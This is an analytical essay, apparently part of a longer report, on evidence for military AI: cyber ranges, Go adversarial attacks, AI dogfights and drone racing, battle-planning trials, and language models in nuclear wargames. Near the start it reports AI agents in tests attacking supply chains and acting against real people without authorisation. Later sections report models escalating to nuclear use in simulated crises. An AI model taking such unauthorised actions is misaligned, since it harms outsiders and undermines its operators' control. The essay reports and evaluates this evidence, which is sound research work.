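### The missing test

No published test has had a model pursue a military aim against skilled, active defenders for several weeks. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, but Zero Energy still had no active defenders.

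On a test range, the goal is full control of the network. In war, a commander might instead want one system to fail for ten minutes, at a time that depends on when aircraft arrive. The AI would have to keep its access through software updates and password changes, leave it unused until ordered to act, and avoid damage elsewhere. To have an even chance of staying hidden for three weeks, it would need to keep the hourly risk of discovery below about 0.14%.

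An AI system would also have to stay within its orders. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In one of AISI's routine tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An officer could hardly use a system that behaves this way in an operation where hitting the wrong network might widen a war.

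One likely reason the test doesn't exist is that it would take so much skilled labour. AISI completed its GPT-6.2 Astra runs within four days because nobody had to defend the network. Twelve three-week runs, each against a team of six defenders, would take 216 weeks of skilled labour, or more than four working years. Shorter runs would take less labour but wouldn't test the patience that a military operation may need.

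The result of a three-week test against good defenders would matter well beyond cybersecurity, because it would be an early check on two claims. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) expects that fully automated cyberattacks would be much better at serving military aims, such as supporting an invasion. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) suggests that AI could learn to run months-long campaigns within years.

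## Whether skill from games and simulators carries over to physical combat

An AI hacker can practise on an exact copy of the software it will attack, but flight simulators only approximate the air, the aircraft and the enemy. An AI trained in a simulator may therefore learn habits that fail outside it. AI has still carried flying skills from simulators to real aircraft surprisingly well where engineers could model the physics and nobody was free to change the task. Results from games suggest that an opponent who is free to change the task is harder to deal with than the physics.

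### StarCraft and Go

The video game StarCraft II resembles war more than Go does. Players build armies and fight in real time, see only what is near their own units, and choose from roughly 10^26 possible actions at every step. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

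DeepMind restricted AlphaStar so that it couldn't win on speed alone. The program had to move a camera around the map, its commands reached the game after a delay, and a cap kept its peak action rate well below that of human players. In a smaller experiment, loosening the cap made AlphaStar play worse, possibly because it focused on fine control of its units instead of learning more strategies.

AlphaStar began by copying recorded human games, which was enough to beat 84% of players. It then trained for 44 days in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. This is a sensible way to prepare for an adaptive enemy, but the matches against people hardly tested whether it had worked, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and opponents couldn't study it and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't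 directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered.

Researchers have tested that kind of weakness much more thoroughly in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs normally train by playing themselves, but the attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

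Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Searching more positions helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to have the program practise from positions that contained the ring. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Both defences worked against old attackers but not against new ones:

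| Defence | Old attackers win | New attacker wins, moderate search | New attacker wins, deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% | 42% |

(KataGo searched 512 positions per move in the moderate condition, which is still superhuman, and 65,536 in the deep one. The two results for practice positions come from different versions of KataGo and different attackers.)

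The attacker that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing the two types resists the ring attack better than a standard one. But that test used an existing attacker, and KataGo's earlier defences had also done well against existing attackers.

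It should be relatively easy to build a robust Go program, because an attacker can only make legal moves. An army that captured an enemy drone intact could test its software against thousands of decoys and flight paths to find one that fools it. The captured drone might not even need to run the same model as the target, since the attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs. However, a novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, which a language model could also use but KataGo can't. The Go results are therefore a stronger warning about narrow systems than about general ones, although Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

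### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

In August 2020 an AI made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the trials. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had graduated from the US Air Force's selective Weapons School.

The contest took place in a simulator that gave the AI a large advantage. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that the AI had perfect information about both aircraft, while a pilot has to judge the opponent's position and movement by eye. This must have contributed to the "superhuman aiming ability" described by a commentator quoted in Breaking Defense (2020). The commentator also said that the AI worked in one specific scenario and that the result was not definitive.

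To repeat this in the air, the AI had to fly a real aircraft, which behaves differently from the simulated one, without endangering anybody. It flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to test control software, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary.

In December 2022, AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, and its partners made 12 test flights in which AI flew the real X-62A. Its first opponents were simulated aircraft, some engaged at close range and others beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

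In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time, as DARPA announced the following April in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. An officer quoted by The Debrief said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

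The AI needed a lot of help from its engineers. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Lines of code are a crude measure, and some of the changes may have been routine. But so many changes suggest that the skill carried over partly because people kept adjusting the software between flights, which would be harder in a war.

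According to Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*, the pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Kaye notes in *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* that the Air Force would not reveal who won. The flights are therefore good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely close to another aircraft, but they give outsiders no evidence that it can beat a human pilot. The F-16's crew were also colleagues in a safety-conscious test, not enemies trying to trick the AI.

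The Air Force also wants uncrewed jets that fly alongside its crewed fighters. The company Anduril completed the first YFQ-44A Fury from its new Ohio factory in July 2026, according to *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026). This shows progress in manufacturing, but not necessarily in fighting. In DARPA's plan for its dogfighting programme, AI would handle the tactics of individual aircraft, which is the part of the work that most resembles a simulator exercise, while a pilot directed the wider mission.

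### Drone racing

The results of drone races are public, unlike those of the X-62A's dogfights. In first-person-view racing, pilots wear goggles that show video from the drone's camera, and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. An equally good drone would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the result doesn't prove Swift was better. But Swift set the fastest time, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. In the other eight, it hit a gate or its opponent.

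Swift learned to fly in a simulator. A controller that trains only in an idealised simulator usually flies badly in reality, so the researchers measured the simulator's errors and added them to it:

1. They trained a first controller in the ordinary simulator.
2. They flew the real drone around the track while an external motion-capture system recorded exactly where it was.
3. They compared those recordings with the drone's own estimates of its position, and with the movements that the simulator predicted.
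4. They built both kinds of error into the simulator and trained the controller further.

In simplified form, the improved simulator worked like this:

simulated movement = movement predicted by physics + measured correction

position given to the controller = true position + random error

The first error was mostly predictable, since the same command in the same situation produced much the same deviation. The researchers could therefore look up the correction from similar moments in the recorded flights. The second error varied from moment to moment, so they fitted a statistical model and drew random errors from it. Both errors depended on the particular drone, sensors and track, so measurements from one hall would not necessarily help in another.

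A team from Delft University of Technology relied less on exact measurement. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) randomly varied properties such as drag and motor strength in the simulator, often by up to 40% or 50%. A controller that can fly all these simulated versions of the drone can probably fly the real one too.

In April 2025, the AI drone system MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout racing tournament in Abu Dhabi, in a hall without motion capture, though Popular Science dates the race to November. No AI drone had beaten a human pilot in an international competition before, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) call the win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for war.

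MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds for two laps, but none of the three champions recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. The simulator had predicted its speed well but not its crashes. In simulation, every version of the controller finished about 90% of its flights. One of the slowest versions finished 38 of 43 real flights, but the version that won the time trial finished only five of seven. Seven flights are very few, but the engineers know that their simulator left out some of the errors in the drone's vision. This gap between simulated and real reliability would be a problem in a weapon, because a commander needs to know how often it will fail as well as how fast it flies.

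Other results suggest that the setting matters a great deal. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone 5–4 in Abu Dhabi, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). In the deciding race the AI drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. A researcher on the losing team said unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could also disrupt it. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one finished.

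These races are physical, but racing on a known course is still a closed task, because the gates don't move, their order is fixed, and the fastest drone to finish wins. MonoRace used a map of the gates to work out its position. When a crash knocked its camera out of line, its engineers corrected the angle by comparing where the gates should have appeared in the images with where they did appear, which worked only because they knew the shape and size of every gate. In combat, an enemy would move the gates or put up false ones. The drones also had trouble with opponents. Swift didn't take its opponent into account, and MonoRace flew into another drone in a race with several AI entrants.

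### Guided drones in Ukraine

Many small attack drones in the war in Ukraine still depend on a pilot who steers by a video link, which the enemy can jam. Hills or buildings can also block the link as the drone descends towards its target. Developers have therefore concentrated on automating the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. The pilot still does the searching and choosing, which are the more open-ended parts of the job.

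In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a successful strike would take about 1.3 drones on average instead of about seven. But the figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may choose the automated drones for targets that are easy to track, which would exaggerate the benefit.

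Jamming, weather and decoys each affect a different part of the task. Once the software is tracking a target by camera, it no longer needs the radio link, so jamming the link does little. Fog, smoke or darkness can still hide the target from an ordinary camera, and better software can't recover details the camera never captured. A drone can steer perfectly into a decoy, and the strike will count as a success unless somebody checks what it destroyed, so a high hit rate may consist mostly of strikes on decoys.

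Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control without a radio signal. An increase in successful strikes could therefore come from better links between pilot and drone rather than from AI.

American trials have produced clearer numbers on how far attack drones can fly. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of attack drone. All 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in the first round of trials. This is fast progress in hardware, but a drone's range doesn't show whether it can find a target by itself.

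### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. To explain this, now known as Moravec's paradox, he argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless despite being very complicated. Abstract reasoning is a recent skill, and it feels difficult partly because people aren't especially good at it.

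At first sight, events seem to support him. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Rodney Brooks expects robot hands in practical use to still be far worse than human hands in 2036. Leading models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam came mostly from misreading pictures.

But drone racing counts against a simple version of the paradox. Fast, precise movement is an ancient skill, yet the network that controlled MonoRace had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and ran on a small chip in the drone. Perception was harder, and the vision system relied on the gates being rectangular. Bahnam and colleagues observe that people adapt to new gate shapes without training.

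How soon AI masters a skill may depend more on whether it can practise easily in a realistic simulator than on how long ago the skill evolved. MonoRace's simulator described the drone with about 30 numbers, because a drone in flight touches nothing but air. A hand folding a shirt touches it in many places at once, and the cloth bends and slips in ways that are much harder to simulate. Robots can also learn from data collected in real homes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were new to them, although the robots still made mistakes. Robotics therefore partly supports Moravec. If simulation is the main constraint, AI should master air combat well before it can clear a building or repair a damaged vehicle.

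### Field results that would show wider transfer

The successes in the air came with good physical models, short tasks and clear scoring. Good physical models will often be available for military aircraft too, because the laws of flight are the same in war, but the tasks often won't be short or clearly scored. A drone may have to search for an hour before a strike that takes seconds, and it may take days to learn whether it hit a radar or a decoy.

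Evidence of transfer without these conditions would have to come from drones that search for targets themselves, in places they haven't flown before, against an enemy who is free to respond. Their users would need to count every launch, including drones that crashed or found nothing, and check what each strike destroyed. A hundred launches would give a rough answer, since a measured success rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

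The trend after the first few weeks would be more informative than the initial success rate, because by then the enemy would have changed its camouflage, decoys and jamming. If the rate fell and then recovered, the recovery would show that the AI itself could cope with an enemy who changes the task, unless engineers had rewritten its software.

Air forces could learn something similar without a war by having the same pilots fly dozens of times against the same AI, using real sensor data, and recording whether the pilots win more often as they learn its habits. They could also give a team a copy of the AI and a twentieth of the computing power its developers used, and have the team look for ways to beat it. In Go, attackers with that share of computing power beat a heavily defended program in four games out of five.

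## Whether AI can plan and command across domains

A headquarters has to combine hackers, aircraft and ground troops in one plan, serve a political aim, and guess how the enemy will respond. AI can now draft such plans far faster than officers, and in one US Air Force experiment the best software also made fewer errors. But a plan without errors can still rest on a wrong guess about the enemy, and the published trials barely test for that.

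### The steps of military planning

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four steps. For a raid on a defended site, they might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The staff works out the aim, the limits and the forces available | The government wants the site destroyed without a wider war |
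| Developing courses of action | The staff drafts several possible plans | Hack the radar, jam it or fly round it |
| Analysing them | The staff plays each plan against likely enemy responses | The defenders notice the hack and switch to a spare radar |
| Deciding | The commander chooses | Hack the radar, with jamming as a backup |

Meanwhile, intelligence officers assess the terrain and the enemy's forces and likely plans. Park and colleagues warn that a mistake about the enemy's plans can undermine all the staff work based on that assessment.

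In April 2026, a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models for much of this work during an exercise in Louisiana against a live opposing force. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade could send its battalions early notice of a mission in under half an hour. The battalions finished their own orders for one defensive battle 72 hours early, which gave them time to build obstacles and rehearse. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and their sensors in ten days.

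But the brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", though he thought AI could help test plans that people had drafted. The brigade's defence held, but there was no similar brigade working without AI to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed.

### The DASH trials

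The Air Force has had better results with the step that Bell left to people. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside the officers who will use them. Breaking Defense reported that in the first experiment, in summer 2025, AI made a staff's decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined several of these tools.

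| Experiment | Task | With AI | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft plans across air, sea, space and cyber | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify options, match weapons and draft plans | Five or six taskings in about an hour | One tasking in about an hour |

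The AI in DASH 2 produced plans quickly, but Major General Robert Claude said that some of them would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons.

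The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It said that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts may be right, because people's plans often fail too, as they did in DASH 3.

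In an hour, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, an officer would have to find and reject about 90 bad solutions for each problem. At a minute each, checking all 300 would take five hours, so faster drafting is of limited use unless software can also do most of the checking.

The DASH 3 figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and Henley gives neither the scoring rules nor the number of plans. The article compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with typical human performance, or the best tool with the best human crew.

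The test was also unusually hard for the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the Air Force deliberately took them outside their normal training. One planner had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. All participants received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which the best software remembered but people forgot under pressure. The company with the 97% score had reformatted the whole briefing so that its software could read it.

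The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, the source of the error that Claude described. People added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The rise to 97% is therefore poor evidence that the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. If software got each step right 97% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

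MASH tested three steps in a row and covered space and cyber operations as well as air, sea and land. The comparison in the table comes from one captain, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). He or she was comparing the team's work with what it had done a week earlier, before it had a week's practice. The participants evaluated the tools while helping to improve them, so they weren't independent judges. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) came out.

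The tools evidently can combine domains, at least when people supply the commander's aims and the facts about each weapon. In DASH 3 the aims were in the briefing documents, so no tool had to work out what a government wants from conflicting orders, as a real staff often must. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment in which the rules of engagement changed during play. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make it a much better test of command.

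Bell's experience and the Air Force's results are less contradictory than they look because they involved different software. The brigade used language models trained on military doctrine, while DASH developers built special tools that accounted for fuel, routes and timing. A language model that is poor at geography could still be useful if it passed route-finding to other software.

### WARBENCH

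Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine language models on 136 battlefield situations from conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of its own forces. These are the results for the best model, a large open model and a small one that can run on a laptop:

| Situation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-3 Mini |
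|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground or desert | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| City | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| War between states | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| "Grey zone" conflict, short of open war | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Sides nearly equal | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| One side more than three times as strong | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues describe the lower scores in harder situations as a collapse. That word fits Phi-3 Mini's scores, but Claude's only declined. The difference matters in the field because a unit whose communications are jammed may have only a small model to rely on.

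Claude also complied with the laws of war at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied, compared with 35% for Phi-3 Mini. Even 92% is low for an operation with many such decisions. If the decisions were independent, the chance of complying in ten straight would be about 43%.

These scores measure how well a plan meets a checklist, and no one tested which plans would win a battle. The experts who wrote the checklists specialised in military law, so they were better qualified to judge whether a strike is lawful than whether an attack is well timed.

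### How AI judges affect the scores

The three language models that marked the plans in WARBENCH were also among the nine being tested. Earlier research has found that AI judges tend to favour their own writing. If GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the judges, had overrated its own plans by 0.1, its average score would have risen by about 0.03, which is roughly its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that wasn't a judge.

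An AI judge can also give different rulings on the same move. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI judges on 378 moves from nine runs of a civilian policy exercise. A judge set the difficulty of each move, and a die roll determined whether it succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls the same, so any change in the outcome came from the judge.

When the same judge ruled on the same moves twice, it changed 3–6% of outcomes if it could only adjust a difficulty from the rulebook, and 14–16% if it could set the difficulty freely. If a wargame's result depends on ten rulings, a rerun would change at least one of them 40% of the time if each had a 5% chance of changing, and 80% of the time if each had a 15% chance.

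Totals can hide this instability. A panel of four AI judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only eight because 24 changes went in one direction and 16 in the other. A stable judge can also be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right.

### Officers who trust the machine

A human check is less useful if the people doing it defer to the software. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, in *Military Strategy Magazine*) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a planning assistant based on GPT-4o, and adopted a plan that ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into the game the players realised the plan was flawed, but one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

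Earlier that month, students at the college had used AI in an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan until the facilitator noted the omission. Because nothing in the scenario pointed to Taiwan, Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that AI can't reason by abduction.

The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. GPT-4o's training data surely included a great deal about China, America and Taiwan, so the model had the relevant knowledge, but its answer left it out. The students made the same mistake, though they can presumably reason by abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now very old. Somebody could easily give the same exercise to a current model and ask it what the students had left out.

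### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models make decisions for countries in simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found language models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China. Rivera's results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are old.

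Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn a model did three things:

1. It assessed the situation and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and then privately chose one, which could be different.

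Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident made a move more aggressive than the player intended. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

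The models' predictions about their opponents are the most relevant part for military planning. In games without a deadline, these predictions were usually fairly accurate. GPT-5.2 tended to be restrained in those games, but it became much more aggressive as a deadline approached. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's record. In another game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

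Payne also counts a third game as a serious failure of prediction, but it is a weaker example because Gemini's prediction was close to what GPT-5.2 chose. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this extreme in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

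### Later tests

Two later studies suggest that the design of the game matters as much as the model, though neither repeats Payne's simulation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the leading role. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of those questions, so a staff officer who repeated a question could easily get a different recommendation.

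*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the 40% to 93%.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93% of runs of Touchent's game, but used nuclear weapons in only 17% of Payne's games without a deadline. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, its rate was between 8% and 23%, even counting threats. The situations differ, so the rates needn't match, but none of them is a general estimate of how aggressive GPT-5.2 would be in a real crisis.

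### What a simulated opponent can show

War-gaming against a simulated enemy is a good way to find weaknesses in a plan. A game might show that the plan depends on a single bridge, or that it leaves no reserve if the cyberattack fails. A staff can run hundreds of these games overnight, which is impossible with human players.

But the staff can't learn from the simulation how closely the real enemy resembles the simulated one. Suppose a plan wins 90% of simulated battles, and there is a 60% chance that the real enemy behaves like the simulated one. If the enemy behaves differently, the plan works 30% of the time. The plan's chance of success against the real enemy is then 66% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Running more simulations would make the 90% figure more precise without improving the 60% estimate.

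Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites Germany's fast-moving offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's fierce resistance in 2022 as events that were hard to predict from experience. Gallitelli also recalls that the Pentagon measured progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the numbers, which were also a poor measure of the enemy's will to fight. The number of plans that software produces per hour is less likely to be exaggerated, but it too is easy to count and has little to do with whether the staff has understood the enemy.

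### Language models in real operations

Evidence from real operations would be more valuable, but most of it is secret. Park and colleagues, citing another report, write that the US military has built Anthropic's model Claude into the Maven Smart System, its platform for analysing intelligence, where it helps to analyse data and prioritise possible targets during operations. They describe this only briefly, without giving an error rate or saying which decisions officers kept for themselves. Their account is evidence that the military finds Claude useful, but not that Claude's priorities are right.

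The most informative figures would be the share of wrong targets before and after human review, because officers could approve every strike and still miss most of the errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% are wrong. Reviewers who catch four errors out of five would leave ten wrong targets on the list. Reviewers who had come to trust the machine, as the War College team did, might catch only one in five and leave 40.

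### Hunter and Bowen's claim

AI seems to have become much more useful to commanders for headquarters work, contrary to Hunter and Bowen's prediction. A brigade commander credits AI with giving his battalions three extra days to prepare, and purpose-built software can now draft workable plans across several domains in under a minute.

Hunter and Bowen could reply that the DASH results do not cover the part of command that depends on abduction. The Air Force can check whether a plan is viable by comparing it with known facts, such as how far an aircraft can fly or which weapon can destroy a target. It has no comparable facts for checking a judgment about what an enemy commander is thinking. The results are therefore further evidence that AI does well when somebody can check the answer, but they do not test the harder part of Hunter and Bowen's claim.

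Payne's games come closer to testing it and give Hunter and Bowen some support. Gemini and Claude both treated past restraint as a guide to the next move and gave too little weight to the approaching deadline. But human leaders have made similar mistakes, and the models were not the best available even in early 2026. AI would have to be good at explaining an enemy's unfamiliar behaviour to refute Hunter and Bowen, and better models would have to keep failing at it to prove them right.

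### A trial that would settle it

Military exercises have a major advantage over war for testing whether AI helps staffs predict an enemy's plans, because the opposing force can reveal afterwards what it was planning. The army could randomly assign some staffs to work with AI and others without it, against the same skilled opponents. Every few hours, each staff would list the enemy's possible plans, give each a probability and seal the answers.

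The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, would then show who understood the enemy better:

score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the staff gave to a plan, and *o* is 1 for the plan the enemy was following and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Suppose a staff gives 70% to an attack in the north, 20% to one in the south and 10% to no attack, and the enemy attacks in the south. The score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. A staff that had no idea and gave each possibility one third would have done better, with a score of 0.67.

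Counting victories alone would take too long. Even if staffs with AI won 70% of their battles against staffs without it, it would take almost 50 exercises to have an 80% chance of showing they were better. Each exercise could also produce dozens of forecasts, although forecasts from the same exercise are related and so provide less evidence than the same number from separate exercises.

The opposing force should be free to deceive and should practise against the same AI beforehand. The exercise should include a political aim that changes halfway through and a cyberattack whose timing affects an air raid. Human umpires who don't know which staffs have AI should judge the battles by fixed rules.

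Because the staffs would write their own lists, the trial would also test abduction. The researchers could count how often a staff's list left out the enemy's real plan, especially when the enemy tried something new. If AI made this happen less often, Hunter and Bowen would be wrong about the central part of command as well as its paperwork. If staffs with AI produced better-looking plans but missed the enemy's real one just as often, commanders would have good reason to keep working out the enemy's possible plans themselves.
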